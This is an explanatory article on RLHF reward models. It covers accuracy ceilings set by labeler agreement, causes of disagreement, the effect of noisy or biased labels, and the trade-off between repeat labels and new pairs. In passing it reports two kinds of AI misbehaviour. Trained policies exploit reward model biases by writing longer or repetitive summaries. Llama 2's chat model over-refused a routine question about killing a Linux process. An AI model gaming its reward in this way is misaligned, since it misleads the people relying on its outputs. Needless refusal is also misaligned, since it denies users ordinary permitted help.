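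On the pairs in the first row, labelers agreed with the researchers 77.7% of the time, 9 percentage points more often than with each other. This doesn't fit the assumptions, because interchangeable people would agree equally often. The researchers may have judged an easier sample, or they may have been more consistent, although they didn't agree with each other especially often. A ceiling of about 80% for the Reddit summaries is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

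### Reported accuracies beside the ceiling

The reward model's accuracy in the table is always within about 2 points of the agreement between two labelers. It is higher in two sets and lower in two, and the errors could explain every difference. Stiennon and colleagues highlight the news result, where a reward model trained only on Reddit posts reached 66.5% accuracy, nearly matching the 66.9% agreement. However, that agreement rate has a standard error of 4.3 points. Agreement rates within one standard error of it allow accuracy ceilings from 62.6% to 82.6%, so the match gives little idea of how much better a model could do.

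InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4 ± 0.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on, and labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. If the true agreement rate was 72.6%, the models' accuracy was about equal to the lowest possible ceiling. If labelers split on InstructGPT's pairs in roughly the same way as on the Reddit summaries, the ceiling was around 80% and the models could have gained about 8 points. Repeat labels on the same InstructGPT pairs would test whether labelers split that way.

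When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on groups of labelers left out of training, accuracy fell to 69.6 ± 0.9%. These groups came from the original team, not from the separately hired labelers who agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Random disagreement can't easily explain the drop, because it would lower accuracy both for the labelers used in training and for those left out. More likely, the models had learned some preferences particular to the people they were trained on. If most of one group likes detailed answers and most of another likes short ones, a model trained on the first group will often be wrong about the second, however consistent each labeler is.

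An agreement rate is best read as one person's accuracy at predicting another's choices. Stiennon and colleagues use this reading when they say that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human. The model was also still improving. In experiments with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and models of up to 13 billion parameters, doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and doubling the model size added about 1.8.

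*The Alignment Ceiling*, a 2023 position paper by Lambert and Calandra, puts the maximum accuracy that reward models usually reach on held-out preference data at 60% to 75%. Lambert and Calandra thought 100% was unlikely on such a complex task, and called for research into the upper bounds for different types of preference data.

With a small panel, the average share of votes that the winning response receives overestimates those bounds, because each person's vote helps decide which response wins. If people have no real preference and flip coins, the winner gets 69% of the votes on average with five people and 75% with three. To avoid this bias, a team can compare each person with the majority of the others, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The majority vote of a small group is still noisy, though, so this method gives a figure below the true ceiling.

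*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic design, reports that a model can predict a single designer's choices with at most 74.1% accuracy. Panels of five professional designers compared images from four models on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. A small model trained on their choices reached 61.1% accuracy, less than half the way from chance to the reported ceiling. On overall preference, the designers' chance-corrected agreement was about 0.19, or roughly 60% agreement on pairs, which would allow a ceiling of about 72% at most. They agreed more on some other criteria, including typography, so both ceilings could be right. But if the 74.1% comes from comparing each designer with a majority that includes their own vote, it is too high, and the model is closer to the real ceiling.

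### Why some benchmark scores are above 90%

NVIDIA's reward model, trained first on ratings and then on preferences, scored 93.7% on RewardBench. By the formula, a score that high is possible only if labelers agree on at least 88% of RewardBench's pairs, so those pairs must be less contested than InstructGPT's.

RewardBench's pairs are much less contested because they were selected for a checkable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Nearly half compare correct code or mathematics with an incorrect version. Others compare a refusal with a harmful answer to a dangerous request, or a strong model's response with a much weaker model's. If careful people would agree on almost every pair, the accuracy ceiling is close to 100%. One reward model could therefore score 93.7% on these pairs and another 72% on ordinary human choices, even if the two models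 are equally good. The first score mostly measures whether a model notices errors, while the second also depends on how well it predicts people's tastes.

RewardBench 2, released in 2025, uses newer and harder prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. When it came out, models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The format alone could account for much of the drop. If a model scores the correct response above each incorrect one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will score it above all three only 73% of the time, regardless of how often people agree.

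### Pooled labels and known judges

The accuracy ceiling also depends on whether the test label is one person's choice or a majority vote. If two individuals agree 72.6% of the time, the ceiling is at most 83.6% against one person's choice, 92.8% against the majority of three people and 96.6% against the majority of five. If labelers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, taking the majority of an odd number of labels doesn't raise the ceiling.

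Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did match groups more often than individuals:

| Summaries compared | Accuracy against one labeler | Accuracy against a group's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion supervised model | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 72.5 ± 3.8% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion supervised model | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 77.8 ± 10.0% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion model after reinforcement learning | 62.3 ± 2.1% | 75.0 ± 9.8% |
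| News, 6.7-billion supervised model | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 80.0 ± 6.1% |

The group figures come from far fewer pairs, so the size of each increase is very uncertain. But all four are in the expected direction, and the reward model was the same in every case. A developer can make a reward model look more accurate just by collecting more labels for each test pair, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used.

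*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that, for questions with a right answer that people sometimes miss, a model's accuracy against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This makes sense when labelers make mistakes independently, because some of the model's apparent errors will be the labelers' errors. Pooling helps less when labelers make the same mistake. If most of them judge a summary's accuracy by looking for copied sentences, the pooled label will favor copying, and a reward model can get a high score by rewarding copying.

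Giving the reward model the labeler's identity can also raise the accuracy ceiling. Suppose half the labelers always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer detailed ones. On a pair with one of each, a model could be right every time if it had the labeler's identity, but only half the time without it. The limit then depends on how consistent each person is. In the small study described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days. By the same formula, that puts the ceiling between 68% and 80% for a model that captures each person's preferences perfectly.

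### Models judging research proposals

A recent benchmark shows how much the choice of pairs affects the accuracy ceiling. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), unrelated to the graphic design dataset, tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

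At first, a preference taken from one researcher's scores matched those of others 53% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect model could be at most 62% accurate, so the data would have been almost useless for telling good models from bad ones. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong reported confidence, which would allow a perfect model to be up to 80% accurate. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs with an estimated 77% agreement.

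The 77% estimates how well people do on the benchmark, and is not a cap for models. It differs from an ordinary agreement rate because each pair's label comes from one confident researcher and is compared with scores sampled from other researchers, sometimes a different one for each proposal. Baig and colleagues think this method slightly underestimates agreement, because some people give higher scores than others. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

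Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested in August 2026, agreeing with the labels on 60% of pairs. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points either way, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. But Fable 5 disagreed with the labels on 40% of pairs, compared with about 23% for other researchers, so human disagreement can't explain all of its errors.

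A large part of the gap seems to come from the models often judging proposals by how well they answered the question that prompted them, especially when both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. That is too few pairs for a precise estimate, but random disagreement between people wouldn't push a model below chance.

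More careful human judgments might also change the target. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong pointed out that researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal. The published schedule allowed 90 minutes for reading 15 proposals and 60 minutes for discussing them. Some of the disagreement came from people misreading a proposal, which more time would probably reduce.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

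A reward model can have high accuracy and still train a bad policy. For example, if a reward model puts 99 of 100 responses to a prompt in the right order but gives the worst one the highest score, it gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so it is 98% accurate. A policy trained to get the highest score will learn to write the worst response. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but training pushes the policy toward responses with very high scores, so a single mistake among them can matter more than hundreds elsewhere.

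Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the supervised model than the last. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with further training labelers liked them less, even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more.

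Accuracy on the policy's own summaries is a better warning sign than accuracy on the original data, but a drop in it doesn't necessarily mean the reward model has become worse. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was 70.8% accurate on the smaller supervised model's summaries and 62.3% accurate on those written by the policy after reinforcement learning. Labelers also agreed with each other less on the policy's summaries, about 60% of the time, which would put the ceiling on accuracy between 60% and 73%. Some of the drop comes from harder comparisons, and the published figures aren't enough to separate this from a real decline in the reward model.

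Average accuracy can also hide a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. Overall, the reward model preferred them 82.8% of the time and human judges 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. A policy can exploit such a bias by writing longer summaries, and the trained policies did write longer ones.

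The larger reward model was 5 points more accurate than the 1.3-billion-parameter version on the smaller supervised model's summaries, but it was worse at detecting repetition. In a test that compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time and the larger one only 58.4%. A doubled title would rarely appear in ordinary test data, so the mistake would hardly affect accuracy. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy could learn to repeat itself, because repetition sometimes raises the reward.

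Two reward models that put every response in the same order can still train different policies, because the size of the score gaps matters. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Stiennon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for their main policies. At that setting, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 7, and a gap of 0.2 multiplies them by about 55. Doubling all the scores therefore makes the policy drift much further without changing the reward model's accuracy.

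Lambert and Calandra describe the wider problem as a mismatch between reward model training, policy training and evaluation in RLHF. Developers often assume that progress on one carries over to the others. Their example is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. They argue that a good reward model is one whose scores track later evaluations, which may not be the one that makes it easiest to train a policy to a high score.

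Accuracy is still useful for distinguishing very different reward signals. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap between a summary and a human-written one. On the smaller supervised model's summaries, ROUGE matched labelers' choices 57.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% and 70.8% for the two reward models. When they generated many summaries and kept the one with the best score, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward models.

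RewardBench 2 ran a similar check on newer models. Scores on the benchmark predicted well how good a reward model was at picking the best of several responses. They predicted performance in reinforcement learning less reliably, and a high-scoring reward model could do poorly there if it was built on a different base model from the policy's.

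## Why labelers disagree and what noisy labels do in training

Two labelers might choose different answers about the moon landing for any of four likely reasons. One of them may have made a mistake, such as missing that an answer has the astronauts landing on Mars. The two answers may be so close in quality that each labeler more or less guessed. The prompt may be ambiguous, since it doesn't specify whether the child will read the answer alone or hear it from a parent. Or the labelers may differ in taste or values, for example if one thinks children should meet words like "trajectory" and the other doesn't. An agreement rate counts all four the same way, but they affect a reward model differently. Only the mistake is clearly label noise, because the labeler would have chosen differently with more care.

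The reason labelers disagree is hard to identify from their votes alone. Of the seven labelers who judged the two wedding-dress summaries, four chose the inaccurate one and three the incomplete one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example from ten contested comparisons to show how people weigh accuracy against coverage. But some of the four may have missed the error, since a fear of crying while trying on dresses is easy to confuse with doubts about trying them on. The close split could also be due to chance. Even if 80% of all labelers preferred the same summary, a group of seven would split four to three about 14% of the time.

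More votes would give a better estimate of the split but not of its cause. To find the cause, a team has to change something and see whether the disagreement remains:

| Cause | The same person judges again later | The labelers discuss the pair | The prompt gives more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Quickly agree | Little change |
| Near-tie | Often switches | Settle on either, or on a tie | Little change |
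| Ambiguous prompt | May give the same answer | Find that they read it differently | Mostly agree |
| Taste or values | Gives the same answer | Still disagree | Still disagree |

These are tendencies rather than firm tests, because people can also talk each other out of a real preference. The researchers in Stiennon et al. reached 95% agreement after discussion, which suggests that lasting differences in taste were rare within that one team.

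Researchers also classify disagreement in other ways. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats it as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources into the data, the task and the labelers, and separately distinguishes random from systematic variation within each source. The distinction between random and systematic variation matters most for training, because a model can learn a systematic pattern, even an unwanted one.

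### Sorting real disagreements by cause

Yeh, Tao and colleagues examined 160 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset (*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, 2024). They ran eight high-ranking reward models on the dataset and counted how many scored the original labeler's chosen response higher. They then drew 40 comparisons from each of four groups, ranging from those where no model did so to those where all eight did. Three people judged each comparison and explained their reasoning. Unlike the original labelers, they could answer that both responses were good or that both were bad.

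The researchers found six sources of unreliable labels. The table gives each source's share of three kinds of problem cases: where all eight models and most of the three people rejected the original label, where most of the people called both responses bad, and where the three people disagreed.

| Source | Everyone rejects the original label | Both responses bad | The three people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
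| Labeling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

When everyone else rejected a label, it was usually a plain mistake. In one case, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original labeler preferred the response that suggested board games again. Mistakes almost never explained why the three people disagreed. For a travel question, one response might suggest shopping and the other a zoo, and the better choice depends on the traveler. Sometimes one person preferred a direct answer and another a follow-up question, or they saw the same fault but disagreed about how serious it was.

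The 2% figure probably understates how often ordinary labelers make mistakes. Yeh and colleagues had their judges write down their reasons, which makes careless answers less likely and gives almost any choice a justification. The first column is also based on at most 40 comparisons. Still, *Diverging Preferences* reached a similar conclusion with different data. It sorts disagreements into ten categories and attributes most of them to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style rather than simple error.

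Both studies assume that labelers usually have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers often don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. People answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract survey question, especially when one response is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

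Labelers can answer with perfect consistency in repeat tests and still not answer the question the developer meant to ask. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Clearer instructions could remove this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement caused by a real difference in values.

### How random flips shrink the score gaps

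The effect of slips is easiest to calculate if they are random. Suppose each label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed, and the true score gap between responses A and B is $g$. The recorded label then favors A with probability

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(g) + e\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big) = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(g)$$

With a reward gap of 2 between responses A and B, careful labelers would choose A 88% of the time. If 10% of labels are reversed, A wins only 80.5% of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. Even if every careful labeler would choose A, it wins at most 90% of the recorded comparisons, so no learned gap can exceed log(90/10), or about 2.2.

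| True gap | Learned gap with 10% of labels reversed | Learned gap with 16.4% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.60 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.63 |

The larger gap stays larger as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. With enough data, random flips therefore don't change which response the reward model scores higher, and picking the best of several responses works as before. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it uses the size of the gaps. Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, so a developer can't fully compensate by weakening the penalty for drifting. At a 10% flip rate, a gap that should be five times as large as another is only 2.7 times as large, so the scores understate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

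The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, the labels imply a gap of 0.78 between A and B and the same between B and C. Those add up to 1.56, but the labels imply a gap of only 1.42 between A and C. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so training finds scores that fit them approximately. Those scores keep the right order if labelers compare every pair equally often.

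Flips also increase the amount of data needed. They reduce the better response's lead by a factor of $1-2e$, while chance still moves the observed vote by about as much as before. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels, so the data requirement grows by roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Reversing 10% of labels multiplies the data requirement by 1.6. An upper estimate of the share of reversed labels in InstructGPT's data assumes that careful labelers would agree on every pair, so all disagreement comes from reversed labels. An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that 16.4% of labels are reversed and that the data requirement is 2.2 times as large. Under this assumption, the multiplier is $1/(2a-1)$, where $a$ is the agreement rate, so it rises to 3.8 at 63% agreement and 5 at 60%.

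These multipliers are rough. The formula works best for close pairs, where even careful votes vary a lot. With 16.4% of labels reversed, a developer would need about 3.9 times as many labels to estimate a gap of 2 as well as with no reversals. But some of InstructGPT's disagreement surely came from near-ties and differences in taste, so the true flip rate was lower than 16.4%.

Doubling the data may also improve accuracy only slightly. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, it added about 1.1 points. If the same held elsewhere, noise that made a dataset only as useful as one 2.2 times smaller would lower accuracy by a little over one point, measured against the same noisy labels.

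### When disagreement carries information

A reward model needs some disagreement between labelers to learn how large the gap between two responses' rewards should be. If nine of ten labelers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 2.2. If all ten prefer A, there is no best-fitting gap, because a wider one always lowers the loss. The size of the learned gap then depends on similar pairs in the data and on when training stops.

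The gap for nine out of ten is the same as the limit with 10% of labels reversed, because one label in ten favors B in both cases. A gap of 2.2 is correct if those labelers really preferred B, but too small if they slipped. A developer can't tell which happened from the labels alone, so removing dissenting votes as errors may make the model too confident.

Differences in taste cause a similar problem. Suppose labelers split evenly between a short answer and a detailed one, either because they are all indifferent or because half strongly prefer each. The pairwise loss gives both answers the same score either way. Equal scores are accurate if the labelers are indifferent, but if they are divided, the scores reflect an average that matches no labeler's preference. *Diverging Preferences* reports that standard reward models fail to account for such divergence.

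Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. If 60% of labelers prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the correct reward gap between the two is only 0.41. With the KL penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 3,300. The policy would almost never write the detailed answers that 40% of labelers prefer, even though the reward model represented the split accurately.

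### Errors that labelers share

More data reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not of errors that most labelers make in the same direction. On pairs of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time. Part of this preference is reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But suppose the longer summary should win half the time on some set of pairs, and labelers choose it 57% of the time out of habit. With 100 labels, chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 points, and with 10,000 by half a point, but the 7-point bias stays the same.

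A reward model can also turn a slight preference among labelers into a consistent one. If labelers chose the longer of two summaries 57% of the time, and length were the only difference the model could detect, it would learn to score the longer summary 0.28 higher every time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did this to a small extent, preferring the longer summary in 60.3% of the pairs from the supervised model, compared with 56.9% for labelers. That difference is larger than sampling error easily explains, though on three other sets of summaries the two rates were closer or the errors were too large to tell.

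Clearer evidence comes from the test with edited summaries. When an improvement shortened the text, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures for a model of the same size, 66.0% and 76.2%. In the appendix, the model did as well as people when the edit lengthened the summary, at 89.2% against 88.6%. People also preferred shortening edits less often than lengthening ones. They may share some of the bias, or cutting words may improve a summary less than adding missing information. The model's rate on shortening edits was a further 10 to 14 points below theirs, which is harder to justify.

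A reward model can also learn something false from correct labels if the prompts are unrepresentative. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question didn't belong. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, while their larger model did so only about a quarter of the time.

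Labelers can share an error even when they have detailed written definitions, and an agreement rate can't reveal it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes people sorting conversations by type of harm. They could assign several categories but often treated the task as if only one were allowed, for example by labeling a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime. They also didn't work through the decision rules before flagging death threats that had no identifiable target.

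Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that inconsistent raters also push results in one direction. They analyzed two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is systematic and that averaging won't remove it.

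The numbers are large, but they don't prove that the inconsistent raters shared an opinion. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale gives an average rating of 50. If careful raters average 80 and 40% of the group clicks at random, the group's average is 68, and removing the random clickers raises it by 12 points. Removing people from small groups can also reverse a narrow majority by chance. The 18.6% is the share of verdicts that changed, which doesn't show that the new ones were right. Random clicks distort comparisons less than ratings. If the order of responses is shuffled, they pull the vote towards an even split, but on average they don't put the worse response ahead.

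### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal reward model by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 with corrupted labels. The original labels range from −3 to 3, and they replaced a share of them with random values from that scale. Random replacement is milder than reversing the labels, because three of the seven values still favor the original winner and one means a tie. The second column shows roughly how many preferences end up reversed.

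| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench, a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model still scored 72.2% on RewardBench after three quarters of its training labels were randomly replaced. Replacement at that rate cuts the better response's lead to a quarter of its original size, so by the formula above, the 8,677 training labels would be equivalent to only about 540 clean ones. The score suggests that a model can learn many of the benchmark's distinctions from very little preference data, probably because it starts from a capable language model.

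When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25% of the labels, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench. Their statement that performance matches the baseline is therefore true of only the first of the two benchmarks. The drop on RewardBench may be partly chance. On its reasoning questions, the model trained on entirely random labels scored 66.8%, higher than the 61.9% of the model trained with half its labels intact. Differences of a few points between single training runs therefore mean little, although the overall decline is clear.

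A second experiment shifted labels one step up or down the scale, turning "better" into "much better" or "slightly better". Even with every label shifted, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, about the same as with clean data. A one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. The results suggest that errors about which response is better do much more damage than errors about how much better it is.

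In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied labels for single responses instead of comparisons. They converted ratings into two classes, reversed some of the training labels and tested the trained models against unchanged labels. When 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, were reversed, an ordinarily trained model's predictions were off by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, reduced the average error to 0.07.

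Much of that difference could come from the shrinkage described above. When one label in five is wrong, the best-fitting prediction for even the clearest case is 0.8 instead of 1, an error of 0.2. Such a model can still put responses in the right order, but Pan and colleagues don't report how often either model did. The effect on trained policies was smaller. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, a policy trained with the ordinary reward model responded safely to 72.7% of requests, compared with 74.5% for one trained with Pan and colleagues' method. On another safety test, the rates were 21.7% and 26.8%.

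### Estimating how many public labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues also estimated how much noise public datasets already contain. The results range from 1% to nearly half:

| Dataset | Original labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in each response | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings of single responses | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings of single responses by GPT-4 | 6.1% |
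| HH-RLHF | Choices between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP, based on Reddit votes | Choices between two responses | 47.8% |

Cleanlab, a program that looks for label errors, flagged about two in five labels in HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets. It compares each recorded label with the prediction of a model that didn't train on that example, and flags the label if the model predicts a different one with enough confidence. The threshold depends on the model's usual confidence, so it is low for a weak model that is rarely confident. A flag therefore means that the model's prediction differs from the person's label, and either could be wrong.

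The high estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP may be unreliable because Pan and colleagues' method judges one response at a time, while these datasets record only which of two responses won. The paper gives few details of the conversion, but the natural approach is to label every winner good and every loser bad. A winner can still be a bad answer, such as the one about what the moon is when it is compared with the one about Mars. A model that sees only the winner may reasonably predict "bad" and so flag a correct label as wrong. This would explain why the estimates are low for datasets with separate ratings and high for those with comparisons.

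Yeh and colleagues trained a language model directly on the original HH-RLHF comparisons, and it predicted 72% of the held-out labels. That would be almost impossible if 39% of the labels were wrong at random, because even a perfect model could then match only 61% of them. Errors could be that common only if many of them followed a pattern that a model could learn. Cleanlab is poorly suited to finding such errors, because a model trained on labels with a shared bias tends to reproduce it. The low figures for the other three datasets therefore don't show that their labels are sound.

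Yeh and colleagues' eight reward models give a second estimate of label noise in HH-RLHF. At most three of the eight agreed with the human label in 25.8% of comparisons, and none did in 7.1%. The 25.8% includes many pairs in which neither response was good. In one, a user asked which dog breed is the smallest. The assistant said it didn't know in one response and asked which type of dog the user had in mind in the other. It would be odd to call the labeler's choice between them an error. Low agreement was also more common in the harmlessness data (39%, the same as Cleanlab's figure by coincidence) than in the helpfulness data (21%), and the three human judges often called both responses in the harmlessness pairs bad.

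When all eight models reject a label, a mistake is much more likely. For example, one labeler preferred a suggestion to ask the dog what it wants for Christmas over a suggestion to buy it a bed or toys. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases they examined in this group to labeling mistakes. If that share held for the whole group, these mistakes would make up about 4.6% of the dataset. The total number of mistakes must be higher, since labelers also make them on pairs where some of the models agree with the label.

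## Second labels, filtering, model labels or more comparisons

A developer with noisy labels and money left can buy repeat labels for the pairs it already has or single labels for new pairs. It can also throw out labels it distrusts, which costs almost nothing, or have a language model label pairs for a few percent of what people charge.

### One label on each pair, or several

Ouyang and colleagues usually bought one label per comparison to save money. Stiennon and colleagues did so to compare more pairs, although they knew that the majority of three labels matched the researchers' choices more often than a single label did. Using one label was probably the right decision for both teams' training data.

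Suppose each labeler picks the response that most people prefer with probability $p$ = 83.6%, which fits InstructGPT's agreement rate if every pair is equally contested. The number of bits that one label carries about which response most people prefer is then

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This works out at 0.36, and the same method gives the value of repeat labels:

| Use of the labels | Labels bought | Total bits | Bits per label |
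|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each of three pairs | 3 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Two labels on one pair | 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Two labels on one pair, and a third only to break a tie | 2.27 on average | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping the vote count | 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping only the majority | 3 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Three labels provide a total of 1.07 bits of information when each is for a different pair, but only 0.63 bits when they are combined by majority vote on one pair. The first two labels on a pair agree 73% of the time, and the third then can't change the result.

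The formula for randomly reversed labels gives an estimate of the effect on training. Taking the majority of three labels lowers the error rate from 16.4% to 7.2%, so a pair labeled three times is worth about 1.6 pairs labeled once, at three times the price. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rises by 1.1 points each time the data doubles. At that rate, tripling the number of pairs would add about 1.7 points, while tripling the labels on the same pairs would add about 0.8.

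If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, repeat labels improve training even less, because a majority vote then corrects no errors.

Repeat labels are a better buy than new pairs when new pairs are expensive. The table assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond its label. Once the prompt and two responses cost more than about two thirds as much as a label, it is better to buy a second label for each pair, and a third if the first two disagree. Always buying three labels is worthwhile only when the prompt and responses cost more than about 1.6 times as much as a label. A short chat prompt from a customer costs far less than that, but a medical case written by a doctor could easily cost more.

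A test set also needs some repeat labels, because an accuracy of 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how often labelers agree on the same pairs. However, single labels on more pairs are still more efficient for finding out which of two reward models is better.

Some teams want to learn about the disagreement itself. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that repeat labels could show where a single model is unlikely to suit all their labelers. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they thought a developer might give more weight to labelers from that group. But measuring a split precisely takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that if 30% to 70% of people prefer one response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence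 required. A budget of 10,000 labels would cover only about 100 to 360 such pairs, so a team can do this for a sample but not for its whole dataset.

### Filtering out doubtful labels

Removing a label after paying for it saves no money, so the remaining data has to be enough better to make up for the loss. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally lowered reward model accuracy. Labels that people gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding labelers who agreed less often with the researchers didn't help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests. (The team did dismiss its weakest labelers, but that saves money on future labels.)

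Weak labels can do harm, because the pairwise loss gives them the same weight as good ones. By the same formula as before, if a dataset's labels are right 85% of the time, adding an equal number of weaker labels helps only if those are right more than about 64.5% of the time, and does harm below that. Stiennon and colleagues' least skilled labelers matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs. The researchers made mistakes too, so these labels were probably right somewhat more often than that, which fits the finding that removing them didn't help.

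Pairs can also be filtered by how much labelers agree on them. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took pairs labeled by more than one person from Stiennon and colleagues' data. The vote was 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on another. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each. The set with a range of agreement levels gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the set with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

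Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. They also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the same order:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
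|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
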